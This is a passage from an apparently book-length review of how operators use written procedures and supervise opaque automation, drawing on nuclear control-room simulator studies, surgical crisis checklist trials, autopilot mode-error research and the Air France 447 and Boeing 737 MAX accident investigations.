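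The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compared approaches to writing emergency procedures in *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985). Symptom-based procedures link each abnormal reading to an action, whatever the cause. If the water level in the reactor is too low, for example, the operators add water, whether a pipe has broken or a valve has stuck open. A related design starts from safety functions, such as removing heat from the reactor. Another combines all the readings to define the state of the plant. EDF Energy bases its emergency procedures on this last approach.

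Operators using an event-based procedure have to hold several symptoms and rival explanations in mind before they can start. A symptom-based procedure lets them compare one reading with one limit, act, and move on to the next step. They don't have to recall a response for each accident, and they can use the page to keep track of their place. They can also respond correctly to combinations of faults that nobody has analysed.

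A general response, however, may not be the best one for the accident at hand. Many utilities therefore used both kinds of procedure, which could contradict each other. The IAEA describes one country's solution, in which operators followed event-based procedures while a technical adviser monitored the overall state of the plant and could order them to switch. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* raises the further concern that different accidents can produce the same symptoms.

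### Crews whose procedures did not quite fit

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, tested whether symptom-based procedures remove all need for diagnosis, so that crews only have to read and obey. They designed four emergencies that the procedures did not fully cover and analysed 38 training-simulator runs by crews at two US plants.

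In the first emergency, the reactor's high-pressure cooling water leaked into a low-pressure system for removing leftover heat. A relief valve in that system emptied into a tank inside the containment building, and the tank burst. The early signs therefore looked like those of an ordinary leak inside containment, and the procedures led crews to the instructions for that kind of leak. Then a pipe burst in a neighbouring building. The instructions included a step to identify and isolate the leak, but no details on how to do it.

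The crews had to work out that one leak could explain the symptoms in both buildings, find a valve that might stop it, and decide whether closing the valve was safe. All 11 crews consulted diagrams of the pipes. Eight reached a single, specific explanation, two concluded that there were two separate leaks, and one had only a vague idea of the problem.

One crew took about 40 minutes. They listed everything that could drain into the tank, dismissed the heat-removal system as an implausible source, and suspected the seals on the reactor's pumps. They checked that closing the valves for the seals would do no harm and closed them, but the pressure kept falling. The supervisor then asked what the alarm printout showed. It listed a high-pressure alarm in the heat-removal system from before the reactor shut down, and within about five minutes the crew had a plan to close off that system.

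Having several people helped crews abandon a wrong explanation. Five of the 11 crews began with a fairly implausible explanation, and three of them later found a better one. In all three cases, the better explanation came from a different person than the first.

At the second plant, the procedures did include instructions for this kind of leak, but eight of the nine crews could not reach them by following the steps. Six checked for radiation in the neighbouring building before any had appeared there, so the check did not lead them to the instructions. The other two never reached that check. Three of the eight opened the instructions anyway because they had worked out what was wrong.

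Crews at this plant could also get caught in a loop between two procedures. Stopping a pump made the pressure fall, which sent the crew back to the first procedure. There they restarted the pump, which made the pressure rise and sent them on to the second. One crew's technical adviser realised they could escape the loop by leaving the pump off, so that the pressure would still be falling at the next check. This required him to understand both the plant and how the procedures fitted together.

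The third emergency began with the loss of the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor. While the crews were trying to restore it, a relief valve on the pressuriser began to leak, although its indicator showed it as closed. The leak lowered the pressure, but so did the crews' cooling of the plant, so they had to judge whether the pressure was falling further than the cooling could explain.

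Five of the eight crews identified the leak. One noticed the level in the pressuriser rising while the pressure fell, looked for a single fault that would cause both, and closed a backup valve within about five minutes. Another crew saw the same signs but treated them as separate problems and never found the leak. The escaping steam burst the tank that collected it.

Roth and colleagues estimate that about 10% of crews had difficulty identifying the source of the problem, since at least one crew did in each emergency. By a stricter count, 8 of 28 crews in the first three emergencies never correctly explained how the main symptoms were connected. The researchers chose emergencies to expose gaps in the procedures, so neither figure shows how often crews would misunderstand a real emergency.

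### Waiting for permission

In the third emergency, the crews had followed an instruction to block the automatic start of safety injection, which pumps extra water into the reactor. The procedure included a printed caution that they might have to start it by hand "if conditions degrade". Six crews discussed doing so while the plant was getting worse, but four held back because they could find no instruction to start it. Afterwards, six of the eight crews said they had believed they could not act until the plant met an explicit criterion.

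These crews had noticed the second problem but thought they lacked permission to deal with it, so the procedure had not simply fixed their attention on the first. They had some reason for caution, because safety injection could have delayed the return of the lost water supply. Roth and colleagues also point out that the procedures would eventually have led every crew to actions that prevented serious damage to the reactor core, though only after conditions had become considerably worse.

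Following every step literally was not always safe either. In the fourth emergency, crews restored the water supply by an unusual route and then returned to a general procedure containing steps that would have cut it off again. Most crews recognised that these steps were inappropriate. But judgement misled two crews with a leaking relief valve, who at first blamed the falling pressure on the cooling and decided against safety injection.

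Understanding the plant also helped crews catch their own reading errors. In three of 20 runs, a crew missed an instruction to switch to another procedure. All three crews noticed two steps later, when they reached an action that made no sense in the situation.

### Alarm floods

One fault can set off alarms in many parts of a plant. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than the operators can read and act on them. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 alarms arrive in two minutes and an operator needs six seconds to read each one and judge whether it matters. An operator who does nothing else will have dealt with 20 alarms after two minutes and have 40 left.

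In Roth's first emergency, the heat-removal system's high-pressure alarm sounded a few seconds to half a minute before the reactor shut down, among many other alarms. Six of the 11 crews were unaware of it. In one of the six, somebody had called it out, but nobody pursued it, and the whole crew later said they had not known about it. That crew's failure differs from inattentional deafness because somebody had noticed the alarm.

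Four of the five crews that noticed the alarm soon identified a problem in the heat-removal system. Of the six that missed it, four learned of the problem only when an instructor, playing a worker in the other building, telephoned to tell them or give them a strong hint. One identified the problem without help, and one never did.

Crews can handle a flood of alarms by setting most of them aside. The IAEA recommends a clear order of priority among the signals that tell operators to start an emergency procedure, with the reactor's shutdown signal generally ranking high. The first actions are the same for many kinds of accident. Operators check that the automatic systems have responded properly, correct any that have not, and only then try to identify the cause. This protects working memory in the first minutes, but the alarm that would reveal the cause may be among those set aside.

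A written record lets crews return to an alarm they missed. Two of the crews that had missed the alarm later found it on the printout. By then, the pipe had burst and the pressure had dropped, so the instruments no longer showed the abnormal reading.

Crews can also manage without the alarm if they are looking for an explanation. At the second plant, Roth and colleagues suppressed the alarm, but all nine crews eventually found the problem in the heat-removal system. Seven found it early by checking what could be filling the tank. The plants and crews differed, so the comparison with the first emergency is loose. Still, a crew that knows what it is looking for needs to check only a few instruments, however many alarms are sounding.

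### Crisis checklists in operating theatres

Surgical teams traditionally handled crises from memory, according to Harvard's *Checklists in operating rooms improve performance during crises*. Cardiac arrests and massive bleeding are common in large hospitals, but an individual clinician may rarely see them. Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013) tested whether written instructions would help in *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*.

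HealthExec's *OR checklists improve adherence to evidence-based guidelines* describes a study in which 17 teams from three hospitals faced a total of 106 simulated crises. The teams included anaesthetists, nurses and surgical technologists, with someone playing the surgeon. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its crises and worked from memory in the others. The researchers scored 47 life-saving actions drawn from medical guidelines.

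Teams missed 23% of the critical steps when working from memory and 6% when they had a checklist, and every team did better with the checklist. After adjustment for factors such as practice and fatigue, checklists reduced the risk of missing a step by 72% (plausible range 58% to 82%).

The difference compounds because a crisis usually requires several steps. If a crisis had ten critical steps and misses were independent, a team working from memory would complete all ten about 7% of the time, and a team with a checklist about 54%. But misses probably cluster in the crises that a team handles badly, so the true figures would differ.

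Because the trial compared each team with itself, it is good evidence that checklists prevent omissions. It is weaker evidence that they save lives, since it counted actions and used simulated patients. The outcome measure also favours checklists, because a list of recommended actions should help people carry out those actions whether or not it helps them understand an unusual patient.

*Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* (2023) cites two other simulation studies of written aids. In the first, on a surgical ward, the aid reduced omitted steps from 33% to 10%. In the second, in intensive care, it raised the number of key actions from seven to nine.

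A larger trial with less experienced doctors found a smaller effect. In *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids* (2022), 80 teams of doctors in training handled 240 emergencies. Having an aid reduced the risk of missing an essential step by 9 percentage points, or 15%, which implies that teams without one missed about 60% of the steps. In an analysis based on whether teams followed the trial's plan, the reduction was 17 points. The gap suggests that some teams had an aid but did not use it. Siddiqui, Ng and colleagues also note this problem in *Impact of Critical Event Checklists on Anaesthetist Performance* (2019). But the larger figure may overstate the aids' benefit, because teams organised enough to use one may also be better at managing emergencies.

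A checklist for a particular crisis has the same weakness as an event-based nuclear procedure, since somebody must first recognise the crisis. Teams in the 2022 trial used the wrong aid 4% of the time. In *A simulation-based pilot study of crisis checklists in the emergency department* (2021), the person reading the checklist chose the wrong one in 1 of 12 runs and took 161 seconds to switch to the right one, a delay that could be disastrous in a cardiac arrest.

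These errors are only indirect evidence about unfamiliar crises, because a suitable checklist was available each time. A team facing a crisis that no checklist covers could not correct its mistake by switching to another checklist. A fair test would include such crises without warning the teams, and measure how long they kept following the closest-matching checklist after the patient stopped responding as expected.

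### Reading the procedure and watching the plant

With a written procedure, people don't need to remember the steps, but following it takes attention. In an earlier, smaller study that Roth and colleagues describe, crews did most of their reasoning about the plant when the procedure required little of them. A person busy finding, reading and confirming each step may have little capacity left to consider whether the steps still make sense.

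A team can divide these jobs. In the leak emergencies, some of Roth's crews split up, with one group continuing through the procedure and the other looking for the leak. Other crews alternated between the two tasks. At the first plant, crews who split up reached the procedure for cooling the reactor after 34 minutes on average, compared with 42 for those who alternated. At the second plant, the averages were 32 and 56 minutes, but only two crews there split up. The crews chose how to work, so the more capable ones may have been more likely to split up.

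Splitting up a crew works only if its members share what they find. In one crew, a member saw that the tank had burst but never told the supervisor who was reading the procedure, and the crew was late to find the faulty system. In another, the group looking for the leak shut off cooling water that the other group needed for its next step. Because the two groups had kept each other informed, they quickly found a way to restore it.

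On this evidence, a written procedure frees attention and working memory when people have time to read it and can choose the right one, or when it applies whatever the cause of the failure. It is more likely to keep them working on the wrong problem when an early misdiagnosis leads them to the wrong procedure, or when they believe they may not depart from the procedure. Training can reduce the second risk by teaching the purpose of each step and when operators may use their own judgement. A supervisor working alone would still have to use the same limited attention and working memory both to follow the procedure and to check that it fits.

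## Surveys and display experiments on opaque automation

Automation can surprise its supervisor without malfunctioning. When an autopilot does something its pilots did not expect, it is usually following its program correctly. The pilots need to know what it is doing and why, but the displays may not make that clear.

### How working automation surprises people

Much of the evidence concerns the flight management system, a computer that can fly an airliner along a route the pilots have entered. It has many modes, and the active mode determines what the system controls, which target it follows and what effect the pilots' inputs have.

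An autopilot can change modes without a command from the pilots. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, collected 28 reports of such changes from Boeing 737-300 pilots. Most often, the pilot had chosen a fixed rate of climb or descent that took the airspeed out of its permitted range, and the autopilot switched to another mode. The switch protects the aircraft, but it can sharply change the rate of climb or descent.

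Other surprises come from a setting that nobody is watching. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000, and they did not update the cruising height in the computer. When they reached the point where descent should have begun, the aircraft flew on level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. Once the pilots started the descent themselves, the aircraft dropped at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its calculated path. Pilots also reported entering a lower cruising speed on one page of the computer without realising that the descent page kept the old speed. The aircraft then sped up when they expected it to slow down.

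Weak feedback makes the automation's behaviour harder to follow. The information is usually somewhere in the cockpit, but a pilot may have to combine a mode label on one display, a target on the control panel and a number several pages deep in the computer. Sarter and Woods point out that pilots then have to remember more and rely more on their own understanding of how the system works. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, they describe this as a drawback of flexibility, because a supervisor with more modes to choose from has more to know and keep track of.

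### A mode error step by step

*Mode Error in Supervisory Control* defines a mode error as carrying out an intention in a way that would suit one mode when the device is in another. This error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a device that responds differently to the same input in different modes.

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, describe a case much like the missed level-off at 10,000 feet, except that the autopilot is working as designed. With invented heights, it goes like this:

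1. A controller clears the aircraft to climb to 15,000 feet. The pilot dials 15,000 into the panel, and the autopilot starts the climb.
2. At 14,300 feet, the autopilot switches by itself to altitude capture, a mode for levelling off at the selected height. A short label flashes on the pilot's main display.
3. At that moment, the controller changes the clearance to 14,000 feet, which is now below the aircraft.
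4. The pilot dials in 14,000, the usual way to give the autopilot a new height.
5. In capture mode, the autopilot does not act on the new number. The aircraft keeps climbing and does not level off at either height.

The panel now shows 14,000, as the pilot intended, so checking it would only confirm the pilot's mistaken understanding of the situation. If the aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute, it will be 1,000 feet too high 21 seconds after the mode change.

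To explain the climb, the pilot must keep in mind the cleared altitude, the actual altitude, the active mode and the rule that this mode ignores new altitudes. These four items could fill working memory, and the pilot may never have learned the rule. The rule is hard to learn from experience because the altitude at which capture begins varies from flight to flight and the display does not always show it.

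The pilot can still correct the problem without knowing its cause, by disconnecting the autopilot and flying down to 14,000 feet by hand. Opacity does harm here mainly because the pilot notices the problem later. It would do more harm if the pilot had to keep using the automation, or if disconnecting it created a heavy workload.

### What pilots know about their automation

Sarter and Woods surveyed 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Of those, 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% said it had modes or features they did not understand. Pilots with such experiences may have been more likely to reply. But even if the automation had never surprised any of the other 752, it would still have surprised about 10% of the pilots surveyed.

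Experience on the aircraft seemed to help pilots understand its automation. About half of the pilots with fewer than 1,200 hours on the aircraft said they did not understand some modes or features, compared with a quarter of those with more.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft in 15 simulator sessions. The crews soon mastered standard tasks, but many still had gaps in their understanding by the last sessions. For example, a pilot who could describe what the automatic throttle does during a normal take-off might be unable to apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

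Mauro and colleagues tested pilots' understanding directly by asking them to explain surprising events in writing. They analysed 178 questionnaires, each covering three of the five events below. The last column gives the share of pilots whose explanations of the event were all acceptable.

| What the pilot saw | Why it happened | Explained correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft overshot the radio beam that leads to the runway, then turned back | The turn was too sharp for the autopilot's limits | 83% |
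| The aircraft ignored a new height and kept climbing | The autopilot had switched to altitude capture | 49% |
| After take-off, the aircraft ignored a command to turn away from a hill | The autopilot was still holding its take-off track | 48% |
| The aircraft did not turn towards a newly assigned runway | The change had left a gap in the programmed route | 29% |
| The aircraft missed the required heights during its descent | The computer's path calculations could not meet them from that position and speed | 21% |

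Pilots did best on overshooting the beam, which can also happen in manual flight if the pilot turns too late. Altitude capture and the take-off restriction have no manual equivalent. The two hardest events also depended on calculations and stored data that pilots cannot easily see.

Captains averaged about 9,400 hours in automated aircraft and first officers about 2,100, but flight experience did not predict who gave correct explanations. This seems to conflict with the earlier survey, in which experienced pilots reported fewer gaps. Confidence may grow faster with experience than understanding does, which would explain the conflict. But the two studies also differed in aircraft and period, so they can't confirm this.

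The scores do not show how well pilots would perform in the air. Some events may not have applied to the aircraft a pilot flew, which would lower the scores, but the pilots also had time to think and no aircraft to control.

Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching pilots what each mode controls, what data it uses, which target it follows, and what it does when it reaches or misses that target. In *What's it doing now?*, a presentation on Boeing's research, Mumaw (2000) similarly criticised training that covered how to use the automation but neglected why and when. Pilots who know this have less to work out during a surprise, but only if they recall it in time.

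### Where pilots look

Randy Mumaw of Boeing, Nadine Sarter, Christopher Wickens and NASA researchers tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines. Each pilot flew a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Three times during the flight, the experimenters artificially changed a mode label to see whether the pilot would notice. Afterwards, they tested the pilots' understanding of the automation.

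The pilots watched basic readings such as speed and height far more than the mode labels. They often failed to check a mode they had just selected or to notice an automatic change. At other times, they looked at a label but didn't work out what it meant for the aircraft. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, which cites the experiment, warns that people can also be aware of information they have not looked at directly.

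Highlighting a mode change only partly helps pilots notice it. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes Boeing research in which pilots missed 30% to 40% of mode changes, even though a green box briefly appeared to mark each one.

Most of these misses are probably harmless, because the aircraft goes on to do what the pilot expected. The dangerous misses involve changes that the pilot does not expect and has the least reason to look for. Mumaw made a related point, that knowledge drives monitoring. Telling pilots to look at the labels more often may therefore achieve little unless they also know which changes can happen and when.

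### How often automation surprises pilots, and how much harm it does

In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that automation surprised each of them about three times a year. At the typical pilot's 28 flights a month, this is roughly one surprise every 110 flights. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and on duty periods longer than eight hours.

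De Boer and Dekker (2017) analysed the same survey in *Models of Automation Surprise* and reported that 90% of the automation surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state. Of the 180 pilots who described their most recent surprise, only one reported damage to the aircraft.

Even so, a low rate of harm can add up across an airline. If 3,000 pilots each had three surprises a year, they would file 9,000 reports, about 900 of them involving an undesired state. If one in 180 surprises led to damage, 50 of the reports would involve damage. But that rate is based on a single case, so it is very uncertain, and the plausible range runs from about one report a year to about 275. Two pilots on the same flight may also report the same event, so the number of events would be lower. The survey gives a fair idea of how common minor surprises are, but it is much too small to measure the risk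 of a serious one, and [accident investigations are better suited to showing how hidden automation behaviour can contribute to a crash].

People forget trivial surprises sooner than alarming ones, so surprises may be more frequent and typically milder than the survey suggests. But pilots who remembered a striking surprise may have been more willing to take part, which would inflate the reported frequency.

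The survey also could not count mode changes that nobody noticed. When pilots recalled the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", 89% said they had discovered the problem themselves, while only 7% credited an alerting system and 5% a colleague. These figures cover only the surprises that were noticed, so they do not show that pilots usually catch unexpected behaviour without help.

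Pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63% of the events. Because aircraft systems are very reliable, De Boer and Dekker think the pilots in most of these cases misunderstood a system that was working correctly. This is plausible, but nobody checked the individual events.

They also conclude that pilots' lack of knowledge mattered more than excessive trust (19% versus 12%). The comparison appears to mix two denominators. Pilots mentioned excessive trust 38 times, which is 12% of the 315 causes they listed but would be 21% of the 180 events. If the 19% is a share of events, as the 63% for malfunctions must be, pilots mentioned the two causes about equally often.

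A surprise did not usually make pilots more wary. Their trust in the automation was unchanged after 59% of the events and fell markedly after only 9%. This may be sensible if they decided that the system had worked correctly, but it means that minor surprises do not reliably keep people alert for major ones.

Automation is only one of the things that surprise pilots. Cruit, Kochan and colleagues (2022), in *Air Carrier Training Recommendations to Address Limitations of Pilot Procedures*, interviewed 50 US airline pilots about events that had surprised them. The three most common kinds were problems with aircraft systems such as the engines or landing gear, environmental events such as icing, and the behaviour of crew members or passengers. Automation surprises may have come up less often because they are usually minor and pilots asked to describe an unexpected event think first of dramatic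 ones.

The pilots generally believed that they handled unexpected events well, though some better than others. There is reason for caution about these self-assessments, because pilots in Casner's simulator experiment made errors with unfamiliar emergencies. The interviewees said that when no procedure fitted, they adapted one they knew or drew on their knowledge of the aircraft's systems. The answers that Mauro and colleagues collected suggest that pilots' knowledge of the automation is often incomplete.

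*Human Factors Associated with Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation* searched 38,655 US incident reports from 2012 to 2022 and found language about startle or surprise in 2,642 (6.8%). The search covered surprises of every kind and would miss any that pilots described in other words, so 6.8% is not a rate of automation surprises.

### Whether transparency helps

If people struggle because they cannot see what the automation is doing, the obvious remedy is to show them. A transparent display might show a drone's current plan, the reasons for it, the expected result, and how uncertain that result is. The need for such displays may grow as designers use neural networks, which are hard for people to interpret.

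Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments published up to January 2021 that compared more and less transparent systems. About half were military, mostly involving drones or support for ground troops.

Nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness. Some found an improvement, others found no effect, and none found a decline. In one line of work, people supervising drones had better situation awareness when the display showed each drone's past, present and projected path. Performance also tended to improve. Several experiments found that people became better at accepting the machine's good proposals and rejecting its bad ones, and none found that they became worse. Response times were less consistent, with some people answering faster and others more slowly.

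Only two experiments found that transparency increased workload. Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that it can improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload, at least when people judge proposals or supervise a system they can take over. The results were unclear for people who only watched the automation.

The 17 experiments are weaker evidence than their number might suggest. The review counted how many results pointed in each direction because the experiments reported their statistics too unevenly to combine. Some had as few as ten participants, so those that found no extra workload may have been too small to detect it. Twelve of the 17 used students or other non-experts.

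Few of the experiments resembled a sudden failure. Participants judged the automation's proposals in six experiments, only monitored it in another six, and had to intervene when necessary in the remaining five. Rejecting a bad proposal while the machine waits is easier than taking over from a machine that is already acting on a bad plan.

### The cost of reading during a failure

Critics of transparency can argue that extra information takes attention just when the supervisor has least to spare. Some experiments in the review support this argument. In one, each look at the display lasted longer when it showed more about the machine's reasoning. In another, people supervising a robot reported a higher workload when it gave them more text to read.

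Skraaning and Jamieson's three experiments with licensed nuclear operators are the best test because they produced both good and bad results. In the first two, the displays showed automatic activity next to the equipment it affected, and the second added spoken messages. Operators responded faster to plant disturbances, detected more of them and found the task less complex. Situation awareness improved only when the messages explained what had failed and why, as well as what the automation was doing.

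In the third experiment, an automated system started up the whole plant, and two separate displays showed its current step, past actions and alerts. Operators with these displays detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked less information than operators without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators lacked the capacity to watch both the plant and the automation, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. This experiment also used a different kind of automation, so it does not prove that putting the same information on the main displays would have helped.

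Ratings of a whole session would also miss a brief overload just after a failure. The review therefore gives some reassurance about the workload that transparency adds in routine use, but much less about the workload it adds in an emergency.

It matters a great deal when the supervisor takes the information in. Suppose, with invented times, that a failure leaves 10 seconds, and the response takes 3 seconds once the supervisor understands the problem:

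- working out the cause from the instruments takes 9 seconds, so the response comes 2 seconds too late
- reading a full explanation takes 8 seconds, so the response is still 1 second too late
- reading a one-line message takes 2 seconds, which leaves 5 seconds to spare
- a supervisor who already knows the automation's plan may need only a 2-second glance to see what has changed, which also leaves 5 seconds

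People have more attention to spare before a failure than during it, and information they absorb beforehand can keep them from falling out of the loop. Information they must read during the failure competes for attention with controlling the machine, so it has to be short. This may help explain why extra information during a takeover made no difference to drivers in Weaver and DeLucia's meta-analysis.

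Supervisors can miss information even when it is available beforehand, as the pilots who overlooked mode labels did. It may be better to put the information next to something they already watch. In the altitude capture example, a mark on the height scale could show where the autopilot will level off, and disappear if the autopilot is not going to level off. The pilot would then see the problem while checking the height, without having to remember what the mode does with a new number.

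A display can also be wrong when the automation fails, as it was during the silent failures in Griffiths's experiment. If the display and the autopilot rely on the same faulty sensor, the display may give the supervisor a clear and convincing explanation of the wrong action. To reveal the error, it would need to compare the intended height with a reading from a separate altimeter.

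## What accident investigations show

Faulty sensor readings set off three of the most closely studied airliner accidents of this century. In each, the pilots had to work out what was wrong from conflicting displays and alarms while the aircraft was already leaving its intended path. Investigators can reconstruct such events almost second by second because airliners record data from the instruments and controls as well as the sounds in the cockpit.

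### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. It was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet, and the captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings conflicted, so the autopilot switched off. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, gives the timing of what followed.

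| Seconds after the autopilot switched off | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The co-pilot on the right said he had the controls, and began to pull the nose up |
| 5 and 8 | The stall warning sounded briefly, twice |
| 11 | The other co-pilot said they had lost the speeds |
| 31 | The left airspeed display recovered. The aircraft was climbing and had lost about 50 knots |
| 46 | The stall warning started again and sounded for 54 seconds. The pilot flying set full thrust and kept raising the nose |
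| About 60 | All three airspeed displays agreed again. The aircraft was near its highest point, about 38,000 feet |
| 97 | The captain returned. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 252 | The ground proximity warning sounded |
| 263 | The aircraft hit the sea |

The original fault lasted about a minute. For the rest of the flight, more than three minutes, the aircraft was in a stall, with its nose up and its engines working normally. According to the BEA's simulation, it would have stayed close to its cruising altitude if the pilot had not touched the controls, though it would have gradually rolled to one side.

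Much of what the co-pilots saw and heard drew their attention away from the nose angle and the climb. The aircraft rolled when the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot flying countered with large side-to-side stick movements. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. Failure messages replaced one another quickly on a central screen, and the other co-pilot read them out in no clear order. None of them indicated that the airspeed was unreliable, although the computers had detected the disagreement between the airspeed readings. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the pilots worry about flying too fast when the danger was flying too slowly.

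Under the Airbus and Air France procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots switch off the automatic systems and set a known nose angle and thrust, which keeps the aircraft safe without any speed reading. Neither co-pilot called for this procedure. Both had practised it in a simulator a few months earlier, but without any of the messages they now faced. In Clewley and Nixon's terms, the emergency differed from the typical version they had learned.

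Two features of the automation made the stall harder to recognise. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to point the nose, had disappeared along with the speed readings. It came back four seconds before the long stall warning, and its bars were positioned for a slight climb. The stall warning also depended on a measurement that the computers rejected whenever the indicated speed fell below 60 knots, so it went quiet deep in the stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed readings and the warning returned. At least twice he responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped.

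Every airline pilot in the simulated stall experiments recovered, but unlike the crew of flight 447, they had working instruments and had not just spent 40 seconds on another problem. When the captain of flight 447 returned to the cockpit, the aircraft's angle of attack was more than 40 degrees. The BEA doubted that any crew could have saved the aircraft much after that, so the crew had far less than 263 seconds to recover.

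### Thirteen other crews

The BEA studied 13 earlier events in which Airbus crews lost their airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in all 13, and nine of the crews had a stall warning. One aircraft went without a valid airspeed for three minutes and twenty seconds, much longer than flight 447 did before it stalled.

Four of the 13 crews did not correctly identify the problem. Two thought the sensors measuring the wing's angle to the air disagreed, and the other two thought the speeds were wrong but not "unreliable", the word in the procedure's title. The recordings and the crews' accounts contained no evidence that any of the 13 had carried out the procedure. In a wider set of 17 reports and statements, many crews said they had found the stall warning surprising and tended to disbelieve it.

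All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe range of speeds and heights even though their crews did not use the procedure, so failing to use it cannot explain why flight 447 crashed. Failing to notice the loss of airspeed readings cannot explain the crash either, because the co-pilots of flight 447 called it out within 11 seconds.

How the crews used the controls separates them much better. The 13 crews attended to the flight path first. They roughly held their existing nose angle or descended to gain a margin, and apart from five deliberate descents, their height changed by no more than about 1,000 feet. These actions were safe whether the fault was in the speed readings, the angle sensors or something else, and in this respect they resemble the symptom-based procedures used in nuclear control rooms.

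An earlier flight resembled the accident more closely. In 2003, both pilots of an A330 operated by the Brazilian airline TAM pulled the nose up when ice blocked the probes. They set off the stall warning several times, but each time they pushed the nose down hard, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The BEA left this flight out of the 13 because it had no crew report.

Thirteen safe outcomes are too few to show that the risk was small. If one crew in five lost control after such a fault, 13 crews in a row would still keep control about 5% of the time. The share of crews who misidentify the problem is also uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 9% to 61%. The BEA could study only flights that had left usable records, and pilots may not have reported the mildest events.

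### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the 737 MAX accidents, the automation kept working and acted on a false reading. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose further up when it was already high. Boeing added software to counter this, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing's pilot manuals did not describe MCAS before the first accident.

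MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with a switch on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed too steep an angle, MCAS started again five seconds later, so one faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

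*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes three flights on which a faulty sensor reading caused automation to push the nose down. On one of them, in October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia took off with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. After several nose-down movements, the crew noticed what the stabiliser was doing and cut off its electric motor with two switches. The captain turned the motor back on, the problem returned, and he cut it off again. They flew on to their destination, adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

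The next crew to fly that aircraft faced the same fault and did not use the switches. Over about six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, an average of at least once every 18 seconds. Interruptions this frequent would make any diagnosis hard to finish. The crew countered each movement, though only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

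In March 2019, one angle-of-attack sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft read about 59 degrees higher than the other. After the automated system MCAS moved the nose down a second time, the crew discussed the switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor and apparently used them. But the stabiliser was still set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder showed brief electric movements of the stabiliser, which suggests that the motor was on again. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people. The crew seem to have recognised the problem well enough to choose the right switches, but they could not get the aircraft back into balance.

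The false reading also set off several other alerts. The captain's stick shaker warned of a stall from take-off. Messages appeared because the two airspeed displays disagreed and the two altitude displays disagreed. The Ethiopian crew also had a general caution alert. Each alert can require a different checklist, and the Lion Air crew who landed safely went through three.

During certification, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, counter it at once with the normal controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Federal Aviation Administration guidance allowed these assumptions. Boeing therefore classed the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

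Boeing also had pilots test the hazard in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the stabiliser's movement and its effects on the controls and the nose. It left out the stick shaker and the conflicting displays that a faulty sensor would trigger, so the pilots faced a textbook version of the emergency. Boeing also expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement, but in the real emergency MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts and stopped when the pilot intervened.

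The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could produce, and that regulators develop proper methods for checking what pilots will do. It also wanted aircraft to show pilots which action matters most when many alerts arrive together.

According to Koenig and Krisher's *Safety board*, written for the Associated Press, Boeing maintained that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a long-standing procedure. None of the three crews responded as the company had assumed. If nine in ten crews would do so, the chance of three failures in a row would be one in a thousand, provided that no other crew met the fault and dealt with it unnoticed.

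The NTSB had stronger evidence about Boeing's testing than about the pilots' responses. It relied on preliminary accident reports, and its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed in a press release that the recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions. The NTSB could show that Boeing never tested the combined alerts, but not how much each alert delayed the crews.

### US Airways 1549 and Qantas 32

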